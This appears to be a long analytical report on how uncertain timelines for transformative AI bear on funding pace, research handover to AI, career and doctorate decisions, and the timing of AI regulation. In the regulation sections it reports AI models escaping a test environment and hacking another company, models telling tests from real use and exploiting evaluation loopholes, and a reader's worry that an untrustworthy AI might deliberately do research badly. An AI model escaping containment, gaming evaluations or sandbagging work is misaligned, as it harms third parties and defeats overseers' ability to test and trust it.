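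Earlier work had recommended spending much more slowly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* advised investing everything while AGI was very unlikely within the decade, spending about 3% a year near the median date, and slowing down afterwards. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* found that the best spending rate was no higher than 5%, even with an aggressive forecast. One likely reason for the difference is that the funder in that paper also values money left over once AGI has arrived safely, while Cook and Corlouer's funder does not.

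Whether funders should save money or spend it now also depends on how much research they could buy once AGI is close. Cook and Corlouer assume that once everyone knows AGI is close, doubling the research budget yields only about 3.5% more research, because few people will have the necessary skills and access. If funders can pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research by then, as Taylor and MacAskill think possible, saving looks much better than it does in Cook and Corlouer's model.

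Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, is spending faster. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. One reason it gives is that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. It says staff time, rather than money, is now the main limit on its grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that its staff closed an open call for proposals to look for people to fill critical gaps. None of the spending models includes a shortage of grantmakers.

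AI companies face a similar choice with computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between improving its AI, safety research and serving customers. Under the paper's main assumptions, safety research that takes computing power from customers should come early. Taking power from customers doesn't change when new AI abilities arrive, but taking it from research on those abilities delays them. The delay gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better services.

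### Handing unfinished research to AI

If AI systems will soon do research themselves, a twenty-year project might not take twenty years. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum post, argues that people should therefore keep working on theory they have no hope of finishing themselves. Automated researchers will need direction, and people can guide them better if they already partly understand the line of research. Otherwise, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. The post applies this mainly to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how ideal agents reason and decide, because work on today's language models can produce useful results sooner anyway.

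The argument works even for someone who is sure that AI will come soon, but its strength depends on how much a head start helps. In the running example, people working alone have a 25% chance of finishing a twenty-year project before the milestone. Let δ be the amount by which their unfinished work raises the chance that AI completes the project in time in the other 75% of cases. The project then keeps

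0.25 + 0.75δ

of the value it would have with no deadline. If δ is 10%, this is 32%. The possibility of a handover doubles the project's value only if δ is about a third.

Readers of the post gave several reasons to think δ is small. One said that AI companies would have to choose to pursue the research, so theorists who lack credibility with company leaders may be wasting their time. Another replied that the companies compete and sell access to models nearly as good as their best, so outside researchers could run the projects themselves. That reply is weaker if companies keep most of their computing power for their own research or stop selling models they consider too dangerous. If progress were very fast, even a 90-day delay in public access could leave outsiders far behind.

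Other readers doubted the research itself. If today's theory is mistaken, handing it to an AI could entrench the mistake, and an untrustworthy AI might deliberately do the work badly. One reader guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful, and suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing. That suspicion may be fair, but it doesn't affect the value of δ. The tenfold cut would fit someone who sees only a 10% chance that AI will take more than twenty years and expects a handover to add no value.

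Ord's remarks about mathematics in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* support both sides. In July 2026 he said that AI could prove impressive theorems but had not shown that it could choose interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics. If so, people need to supply the questions, which makes their early work more valuable. But AI might then fail to finish a theory that still lacks its central ideas. AI's success that September with a problem of Millennium Prize rank does not settle this, because mathematicians had already posed the problem.

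The prospect of a handover also changes which work people should do first. One reader suggested finding out whether an approach is workable and how people can check an AI's results. Another suggested postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap. Measurements that take years to collect should start now, since faster researchers can't speed them up. One reader's example was studies that follow people as they age.

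### One researcher and the whole field

Nobody seems to have published a count of how much of the field's effort goes to each period in which transformative AI might arrive. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams work by subject and hedge across dates, but it does not say how it divides the billion dollars between them. Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach, which Shah and colleagues describe, leans towards early arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises funders to pay for research that reduces uncertainty relevant to decisions. A count would be an inexpensive example, since each funder would only have to record when a grant's work should become useful and whether it could have waited.

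The count matters because one researcher is too small a part of the field to change the returns in any window. The proportional rule therefore doesn't tell them to divide their own time. They should choose the window with the highest value of

(pᵢvᵢ / xᵢ) × sᵢ,

where xᵢ is the field's present effort and sᵢ is how productive this person would be there. If the field already follows the rule, the first part is equal for every window and researchers should simply do what they are best at.

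Suppose instead that the field puts 80% of its effort into the earliest window and 12%, 5% and 3% into the three later ones (these figures are invented). With the running example's weights, an hour of work is worth 3.3 times as much in the second window as in the first, even though the first has twice as much at stake. A researcher should keep working on the first window only if they are more than 3.3 times as productive there as in the second, and a specialist in securing today's models might well be.

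## Career plans

Before choosing an arrival window to work on, many people have to decide whether to start work immediately or train first. For example, a graduate with a 40-year career beginning at the start of 2027 could start direct work on AI risk immediately, or spend five years training and then achieve more each year. This comparison initially assumes that the graduate achieves nothing while training and that their influence ends when transformative AI arrives.

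### Five years of training

A future working year counts only if AI has not arrived by then, so the graduate should weight each year by the chance that it hasn't. For someone who starts work after *s* years, the expected number of working years is

W(s) = ∫ₛ⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt,

where F(t) is the chance of arrival within *t* years. In the running example, W(0) is 13.7 years and W(5) is 9.4. Training therefore pays if it raises yearly impact by more than 13.7/9.4 − 1, or about 46%.

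The table compares this with the answers the graduate would get by treating a single date from the same forecast as certain.

| Arrival date used | Working years if starting now | Working years after training | Gain in yearly impact needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.0 | 0 | No gain is enough |
| Median | 9.0 | 4.0 | 125% |
| Mean | 17.6 | 12.6 | 40% |
| 90th percentile | 39.8 | 34.8 | 14% |
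| Whole distribution | 13.7 | 9.4 | 46% |

Treating the median as certain gives a figure nearly three times too high, because it leaves out all work after the start of 2036, and three quarters of the trained graduate's 9.4 expected years fall after that date. Treating the 69th percentile date as certain would give the right answer. But the matching percentile varies with the length of training, from the 64th for one year to the 74th for ten, so nobody can find it without doing the full calculation first.

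Each year of training needs to raise a student's yearly impact by about 8%, which compounds to about 46% over a five-year course. A student can therefore review a long course one year at a time. For someone with a year left, finishing the degree needs to add only about 8% to their yearly impact, however badly the first four years went.

A faster forecast raises the threshold. If we fit a lognormal curve to Greenblatt's 25% and 50% dates for the automation of AI research (two and a half years and five years away), the threshold for five years of training is a gain of 90%, or about 14% per year, compounded. This is probably too high, since people may keep some influence after AI research is automated.

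### Changing the assumptions

The 46% depends on several simplifications, and relaxing them moves it in both directions.

| Change | Gain needed from five years of training |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| A year of work after arrival is worth a quarter of a year before it | 28% |
| A year of training achieves half as much as a year of direct work | 23% |
| Work becomes 5% less valuable each year, because more people join the field | 88% |
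| Only people in post when AI arrives have any influence | 51% |

Doctoral students often publish useful research, so the third row suits many doctorates better than the first. The fourth row matters most. Even a modest yearly fall in the value of extra work nearly doubles the threshold, because the graduate spends the most valuable years in training. If the third and fourth rows both apply, their effects almost cancel out, and the threshold is 44%.

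Levin does a similar calculation for a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. He assumes the degree raises yearly impact by 40% until the end of 2036, after which the rest of the person's record matters more. If AI is certain to arrive at the end of 2033, taking the degree and skipping it have equal impact, since seven years of work equal five years at 1.4 times the impact. If the arrival date follows a probability distribution instead, taking the degree has slightly more impact.

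Levin then switches from arrival dates to Greenblatt's dates for the most important decisions, with 15% before 2029 and 45% from 2029 to 2036. Going straight to work scores 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45, or 63. But when he triples the weight of the years before 2029, going straight to work scores 87 and the degree 60. The degree would then have to double the graduate's yearly impact to catch up.

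Any multiplier above 1.2 reverses the result, so it would not have to be close to three. Levin is on a four-year leave from his master's course and says he probably won't go back, though he does not think everyone should skip a master's.

### Ord's book

Some projects have most of their effect at the end. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years from planning to having an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. In the running example it would keep 69%.

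Ord doubted whether to write *The Precipice*, his earlier book on threats to humanity, because he thought AGI might be too close. There turned out to be enough time, and he now often meets people working on those threats who say the book led them to that work. After *The Precipice*, he thought it was too late to write another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. In the running example, a five-year project has to be 1.44 times as good as a quick alternative to be worth choosing, and a ten-year project about 2.2 times as good. Ord offers no data on how often people's options differ by that much, but the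 thresholds are low enough to make his guess believable.

He adds that the present neglect of AI safety and governance sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If neglect doubles the value of work done now, Ord's book has to be 2.5 times (2 / 0.8) as good as the quick alternative.

### Same forecast, different careers

Two people can accept the running example in full and still have good reason to make opposite choices. Age is one cause.

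| Years left to work | Gain needed from five years of training | Gain needed if AI never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46% | 14% |
| 20 | 69% | 33% |
| 10 | 152% | 100% |

Older people also tend to gain less from training, because they already have much of the skill and standing it would give them. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, made this point in a May 2026 interview for the charity. He thinks established people can concentrate on early arrival, while younger people should usually aim somewhat later. A student who has just started college might not graduate before an arrival in 2029, but after ten years of working their way up in government, they might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much.

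In the running example, spending ten years working toward an influential post, with no impact along the way, leaves 6.5 expected working years. This is worthwhile if the person ends up at least 2.1 times as influential, which is far below Todd's range. But his range describes people who reach an influential post, and many don't. If success means ten times the influence and failure means no gain, the chance of success has to be above about 12%. A planner who treated the median as certain would never start, because AI would arrive a year before the ten years were over.

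Todd suggests that people ask when their own impact will peak, an approach that The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* also describes. A person's ability to help grows with experience, while the value of each extra worker falls as the field fills up. Todd puts the best year where the two curves cross, but strictly it is where their product is highest, which is when ability is growing by the same percentage as the value of extra work is falling. Part of that fall comes from the chance that AI has already arrived. In the running example, this chance alone lowers the value of extra work by 8% to 9% a year in the early 2030s, so someone whose abilities grow by 20% a year has not yet reached their peak, and someone whose abilities grow by 3% has probably passed it.

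The best arrival date to plan for also depends on a person's position and skills. A security engineer at a leading AI company can help prepare for an arrival next year, but a student of Chinese politics probably can't. Suppose the engineer could achieve 10 units by working only on early arrival or 4 by working only on late arrival, and the student 1 or 8. If each splits their time equally, together they achieve 5.5 units for early arrival and 6 for late. If the engineer works only on early arrival and the student only on late, they achieve 10 and 8. The community is then better prepared for both dates, even though each person prepares for only one.

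Someone who cares about the combined impact of everyone's work can accept a high chance that their own work will come too late, or turn out to have been rushed needlessly, as long as others are planning for other AI arrival dates.

### Whether to start a doctorate, or leave one

80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* gives different advice by career stage. People with some experience, typically aged 25 or over, should spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. If they can't get a job, they should work out the minimum extra skills and contacts they need. People just starting out should look for an entry-level job or a fellowship, and otherwise spend one to three years building skills. By the calculation above, one year of training has to raise yearly impact by 8% to be worthwhile, and three years by 26%, which is a modest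 requirement for someone with few skills.

Not everyone who wants direct work can get it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. A graduate with no offers of direct work doesn't give up 13.7 years of it by training. Applying first takes a few months at most and shows whether training would mean giving up direct work.

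A doctorate is the hardest case because it takes so long. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, told a conference at Stanford in June 2026 that if AGI comes within three years, the usual path from doctorate to permanent post is no longer a safe plan. A single prompt to a new model might soon outdo two years of a researcher's work, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). Sohl-Dickstein advised young researchers to choose problems that benefit as computing power grows. Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, warns that students who start a doctorate could be "throwing away" years of their lives, Fortune reports.

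*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctorate in AI safety, relies less on timelines. It argues that most academic papers change nothing, that universities lack the computing power and model access for much important work, and that students wait months to learn whether an idea was good. Those criticisms would count against a doctorate even if AI were fifty years away. The essay does accept that doctorates build research judgement and help in careers such as governance, and that a good programme can be easier to get into than a safety organisation.

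In an older post that mainly gives Adam Gleave's views, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan recommend a doctorate to people who want to lead research, which means choosing the ideas as well as carrying them out. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell at once whether it is promising, so a student who proposes one every week learns much faster than by testing each one. Working as an engineer on someone else's project teaches execution better but gives less practice in choosing what to study.

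Becoming a research lead takes an estimated five years, which makes the path unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years and much more attractive if it is ten years away. If transformative AI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, the training would have to double a person's yearly impact to be worthwhile. That seems plausible for someone who would otherwise never lead research, but unlikely for someone who wants to be an engineer.

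Phillip Isola, who supervises doctoral students at MIT, thinks this is one of the most exciting times to start a PhD. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), he imagines a student who works on cancer diagnosis and has heard that AI will cure cancer in N years. Isola replies that many people will need a diagnosis before then, and asks, "What if N years becomes 10N?" He also argues that a doctoral student can change direction when the field does. Chu expects governments and companies to value trustworthy people who can keep up with AI systems and direct them (*In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, 2026).

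Much of this dispute comes from different assumptions about when AGI will arrive. Sohl-Dickstein's warning applies if it comes within three years, which has a 17% chance in the running example, and Isola's reply applies if it comes much later. The student has to plan for both cases, so a doctorate that lets them publish useful work early, change topic and leave after two years is much less risky than one tied to a supervisor's five-year grant.

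Leaving a doctorate is easier for someone who planned for the possibility. Before starting, the former student in Germany had resolved to review the decision later and quit if it no longer made sense. By the time of that review, they were unhappy and unproductive and had stopped believing in the work. They say leaving turned out very well. A reader of the essay objected that a doctorate is still the easiest way for people without one to get research funding, and that students can attend fellowships and training programmes alongside it.

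Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared AGI might kill her before she could graduate, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, which cites an interview in Forbes. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In the running example, the chance of arrival during a four-year degree that starts in 2027 is 24%. That is a serious risk, but on its own it would justify leaving only if the student had useful work to go to.

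### Pay, savings and burnout

Training also has to pay off financially. Suppose a student gives up a $100,000 job for a $40,000 stipend, and any raise from the doctorate ends when AI arrives. The expected loss over five years is about $260,000, and the student has 9.4 expected years to earn it back, so the doctorate has to raise their later salary by about $28,000 a year. If the student treats the median arrival date as certain, the required raise is $75,000 a year.

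Nobody knows whether pay will hold up until then. Todd thinks unemployment of around 10% is quite likely, but he also expects partial automation to raise wages in many jobs before full automation lowers them. He cites an Epoch AI model in which wages rise tenfold, then crash some years after AI can do every task, but keep rising if 1% of tasks stay with people. He therefore advises people to move towards whatever AI can't yet do, rather than look for a job that will be safe for forty years. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* recommends learning to use AI to solve real problems, which people can often do in their current job and which is useful whenever AI arrives.

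Todd is relaxed about the distant future because he thinks a secure job would not help in an AI catastrophe, and if things go well, society will probably be rich enough to look after everyone. His interviewer replied that this depends on how countries share the wealth. Todd's argument also leaves out the possibility that AI arrives late. In the running example, someone who spends their savings now would have a 46% chance of still living in a world without transformative AI in ten years, and a 15% chance in thirty. Even an early arrival could make savings more important, since Todd expects AI to shift income from workers to people who own assets.

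Burnout does more damage to a career than most people who rush would guess. In the running example, someone who works at full stretch for three years and then has to leave the field for good gets 2.8 expected working years, compared with 13.7 at a sustainable pace. To accomplish as much overall, they would have to achieve 4.9 times as much per year, or about three times as much if the value of work falls by 5% a year. Short bursts with time to recover are much easier to justify. A doctorate is not a reliable way to avoid burnout either, since Gleave and his co-authors and the former student all warn that doctoral students often suffer from poor mental health.

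80,000 Hours has shifted its strategy towards AI and acknowledges that it is "taking a bet" that may not pay off. A person who makes a similar bet can't spread the losses over staff and donors, as an organisation can. SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) mentions Todd's "ABZ" method for managing this risk, in which plan A is the preferred path, plan B is a nearby alternative, and plan Z is a fallback the person could live on if both failed. For someone who leaves university for AI safety work, plan Z might be a right to return to the course and six months' rent.

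Planning for late arrival also means protecting one's reputation. Ord advises people who take that possibility seriously to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if the next few years pass without a transformation. A researcher who tells colleagues there is a one-in-three chance of transformative AI within five years can still work with them in 2032 whether or not it arrives, but that will be harder for a researcher who tells them careers no longer matter.

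## Regulation

A legislature that misjudges when AI will arrive often needs years to change course, while a graduate who makes the same mistake can change plans within months. The legislature's rules also bind people who never accepted the forecast. Lawmakers have to choose three dates: when to create legal powers and hire staff to use them, when companies' duties begin, and when the rules expire. They may need to use a different percentile of the forecast for each date.

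### Powers, duties and expiry dates

In the running example, a law that takes three years to pass and come into force has the same 17% chance of being too late as any other three-year project begun at the start of 2027. If parliament has already enacted the powers and a minister needs only six months to activate them, the chance is under 1%.

A regulator's powers and staff cost little compared with the duties it may later enforce. Like a government evaluation team, they should be ready by about the forecast's 5th percentile, in spring 2028. A law that takes three years to pass can't meet that date, so parliament should start at once. The duties are more expensive, because companies have to test models, write reports or hold back products from the day they take effect. If starting a year too late is only three times as bad as starting a year too early, the duties should begin in early 2031.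 A single law can create the regulator immediately and let it decide later when the duties begin.

Expiry dates call for a late percentile of the forecast. A law has to last until late 2066 to have a 90% chance of being in force when AI arrives, but nobody can write sensible testing rules for 2066. A law that expires after five years has a 69% chance of lapsing before AI arrives. Even if parliament has an 80% chance of renewing it each time, it has only about a two-thirds chance of being in force when AI arrives. Lawmakers can get around this by making the powers permanent and the detailed rules temporary. A regulator can replace a lapsed testing rule in months, whereas parliament may take another three years to restore a lapsed power. But a permanent power is open to abuse for longer, so courts need to be able to review how officials use it.

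### How long laws take

Three years is only an illustration, since the time needed to regulate AI varies. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. California's governor vetoed a strict AI bill in 2024, but the state then moved faster than the EU. Its legislature took up a less strict bill in January 2025, which became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and took effect a year later.

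| Law | Time from proposal to effect | Chance that AI arrives first, if lawmakers start at the beginning of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | 5.3 years | 32% |
| California's law, counted from the vetoed bill | 1.9 years | 9% |
| California's law, counted from its own introduction | 1 year | 3% |
| EU law postponing part of the AI Act | 7 months | 1% |

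The last row shows that even the EU can legislate quickly. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, lawmakers gave the postponement "utmost priority" because the duties were about to begin in August 2026. But the postponement eased a burden on companies, which probably meets less resistance than imposing one.

Officials can act fastest when they already have the power to do so. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Conner (2026) recounts in *The Many Open Questions*. The models were available again on 1 July.

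### Rules tied to capabilities

Lawmakers can avoid choosing a year by tying a duty to what AI can do. In an "if-then" commitment, a developer or government agrees in advance that if a model reaches a stated ability, certain safeguards must be in place before anyone trains it further or releases it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a similar case. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. Acting when tests fail to rule out a danger gives more time than waiting for proof.

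A rule of this kind works only if

W > D + R,

where W is the time between the warning sign and the danger, D is the time it takes to notice and confirm the sign, and R is the time it takes to respond. Suppose W is lognormal with a median of one year and a spread of 0.8 (both invented).

| Time needed to confirm the sign and respond | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|
| 3 years, to pass a new law | 8% |
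| 9 months, to confirm the sign and then activate an existing power | 64% |
| 6 months, to activate an existing power after an obvious sign | 81% |
| 2 months, to enforce a duty already in force | 99% |

A government that waits for a warning sign before legislating will almost certainly act too late, but it will probably be in time if the powers it needs are already in law.

The alternative is a duty that begins on a fixed date. If it begins at the 10th percentile, the start of 2029, it has a 90% chance of being in time, compared with 81% for a capability rule with a six-month response. But companies would have to comply for almost 16 years on average before AI arrived, compared with about 11 months under the capability rule. If being late causes a fixed loss, the dated duty is better only when that loss is more than about 160 times the yearly cost of compliance, which it might be for an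 AI takeover. If the regulator can respond within two months, the capability rule is more likely to be in time than the dated duty and also burdens companies for less time.

The warning sign may be hard to detect. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after release. A regulator that relies on one test could detect the warning sign late or miss it entirely.

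Computing power is easier to measure. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's threshold is 10²⁶. Before training begins, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so the warning can come months before the model exists. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. If, for illustration, the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need only 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Bengio and colleagues also find that developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, partly by letting them use more computing power for each answer, and a threshold based on training alone misses some of that improvement. Regulators could use the computing threshold to decide which models to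 test, and the test results to decide which duties apply.

Companies also dislike not knowing when a duty will start. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that in 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for most of them. The final law has fixed dates instead, and the minister who announced it praised the greater legal certainty. Lawmakers may face the same pressure for fixed dates when they write rules tied to AI capabilities.

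### What early rules can get wrong

A rule written years before AI arrives may regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and lawmakers wrote most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If the Act had passed quickly in its original form, it would have done little about the risks that now worry governments most.

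Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject using AI risk probabilities in policy, give more examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. A law may classify all of insurance as "high-risk", whether an insurer uses AI to decide claims or only to read scanned forms. A law that recognises only full automation and human decisions discourages new kinds of oversight in between. They also warn that licences and limits on who can build powerful AI would reduce competition, so many products would depend on a few models and share their weaknesses. If such a rule is introduced ten years early, it protects established companies from rivals for ten more years.

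Regulation may delay the benefits of AI too, because even the prospect of stricter law can deter inventors. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability might be extended.

These harms depend heavily on the type of rule. A duty to report serious incidents delays few products and remains useful if the technology changes. A licensing system can cause all three harms, so introducing such a system early needs a much stronger argument.

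### What waiting costs

Waiting for better evidence can make a technology harder to regulate, a problem often called the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

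Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried about technologies that become hard to change over decades. But if AI research speeds itself up, the period when the evidence is good enough and the options are still open could last only months, or might not exist.

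Ministers who resolve the dilemma by choosing the forecast they like would be making the same mistake as the mayor beside the volcano in Toby Ord's essay for Forethought. The mayor plans for no eruption because the experts consider that outcome credible too. Ord replies that uncertainty obliges the mayor to take every credible outcome into account. The mayor doesn't have to evacuate the town today. With a 20% chance of an eruption, evacuation would be worthwhile only if it cost less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent. Marking the roads out of town and rehearsing an evacuation cost far less, and the mayor can do both this year. A campaigner who treats 2027 as the only date that matters also ignores other credible outcomes.

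Ord also argues that ministers can't wait for the uncertainty to go away, because it probably won't until AI is almost here, and by then they will have only the bluntest options left. The American action against Anthropic in June gives some idea of what he means. An export control can take a model away from its users, but it is a poor way to require a particular test or safeguard. A government that wants more precise tools has to create them beforehand.

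### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have modelled how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful, and two of the models give opposite results.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks. If it does, each industry using it has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage is between one and five times what the industry produces. In their numerical example, people start with a 20% belief that the disaster is coming, and if it is, the average wait is 20 years. Every quiet year is good news, so the belief μ falls according to

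dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ), with λ = 0.05.

After 20 quiet years it is about 8%, and after 40 it is 3%.

In the paper's model, adoption of a new technology should be very slow. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. The paper's equations imply that no industry should switch in the first 18 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the first industries should switch after about 9 years, but full adoption should take almost 60. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay loses little of their value. Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy in the paper is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date.

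Gans changes one assumption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger just by waiting, even if nobody uses the technology. In Gans's model, they learn only by using it, so delay teaches them nothing. There are two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each, and if the technology is harmful, which has probability μ, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. A planner who adopts fully in the first period finds out whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. With δ as the weight on the second period, this is worthwhile when

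b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0.

Suppose b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. Without learning, the planner should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to 39%, because the planner accepts a likely loss now in return for knowing what to do later. (The 2024 draft has a sign error in its final formula, which would put the limit at 61%.)

The result is weaker when adoption can't be undone. With the same numbers, immediate full adoption is best only if the chance of harm is below 15%. If the chance is 20%, the planner should start at about 69% of full adoption and watch what happens.

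The two papers therefore differ mainly on whether regulators can learn about a danger without letting the public use the technology. They probably can't for some harms, such as the effect of chatbots on schools, but laboratory tests reveal a good deal about others. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. People learned about this danger during a test, although the test harmed another company.

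Neither model gives a government a percentile to plan by, since neither includes an arrival date or the time a law takes. Gans assumes that society survives the harm and can respond to it, and his examples are lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, so his argument doesn't support learning about an AI takeover by trial. Still, both papers support building the capacity to test AI models early. Testing lets people learn without wide adoption, and good monitoring makes it easier to reverse course when harm appears.

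### Resilience instead of prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely less on anticipating harm and more on *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend measures such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical experts in government. They call most of these "no regret" policies. They concede that others, such as encouraging open models that anyone can download, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still have governments pursue those cautiously and prepare to change course.

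*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, calls measures "extraordinary" if they act on harm nobody has yet shown, restrict people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. It argues that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. It also argues that restricting access to powerful models delays their spread by a few months at most, because openly available models soon catch up. To gain more time, governments would need ever stricter controls over research and publication. The paper instead favors funding better screening of synthetic DNA orders and security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids.

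A delay of a few months can still help if defenders are ready to use it. Software companies might fix a serious flaw in two months, so a three-month restriction would protect their customers, but it would do little for a hospital that needs two years to replace its computers. Resilience also takes time to build, often a long time, because it depends on budgets, new laws and cooperation between agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work. Someone who accepts their argument should want the slow parts to start now, as should someone who plans by the early percentiles.

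People who worry about an AI takeover will be less satisfied with resilience. It depends on society being able to recover from the first disaster, and an AI that has taken over might not allow that. A government that sees a substantial chance of a takeover also needs the power to stop a model before its release.

### Current laws and timetables

The table compares the main rules with the running example. The last two columns are inferences from the timetables, not dates that lawmakers have given for the arrival of AI.

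| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Earliest arrival it would be in time for | Chance that AI arrives sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over developers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2026 | Mid-2027, if the Commission can act within six months | Under 1% |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Due on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products | The same dates | 2% or 7% |
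| US access to models before release | Formally voluntary | Early 2027, if companies cooperate | Close to zero |
| California's frontier law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Any date, but mainly for disclosure | Zero |
| A British AI law | No bill yet | End of 2030, if international principles take a year and the law three more | 24% |

The EU has the strongest powers. Christoph explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model with access to its source code, and then require changes or remove the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models after OpenAI's agents escaped.

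The office's staffing is further behind than its legal powers. The unit that enforces the rules for the most advanced models had 36 people in July, according to Stan. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In the running example, AI has a 17% chance of arriving before 2030.

The first real cases also suggest that six months is an optimistic estimate of the response time. OpenAI's models escaped in July, and the Commission gained its powers on 2 August. In November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what they had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal cases may open in December or January. A final decision would come later. *AI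 must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also notes that some lawyers argue the Act doesn't cover models a company is only testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers may begin only when a model is released, which could be too late if the model is dangerous inside the company.

EU lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules so that the necessary standards and support measures would be in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The rules cover uses such as hiring, education and border control, so the delay probably matters little for transformative AI. It would matter more if AI already in use did serious harm in those areas before December 2027.

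The American system could act sooner but is much less predictable. President Trump's June 2026 order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the framework workable but thinks it should be mandatory. It may be less voluntary in practice than it looks. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system because the government has also used export controls against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit a release.

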